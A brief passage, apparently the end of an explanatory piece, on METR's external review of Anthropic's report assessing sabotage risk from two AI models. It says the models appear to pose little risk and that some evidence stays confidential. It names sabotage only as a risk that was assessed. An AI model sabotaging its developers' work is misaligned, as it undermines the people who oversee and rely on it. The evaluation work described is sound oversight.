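Readers who trust METR's judgement should be somewhat more confident that these two models posed little risk of sabotage. Others can check the public evidence in Anthropic's report, but the answers to METR's questions and the computing estimates remain confidential.
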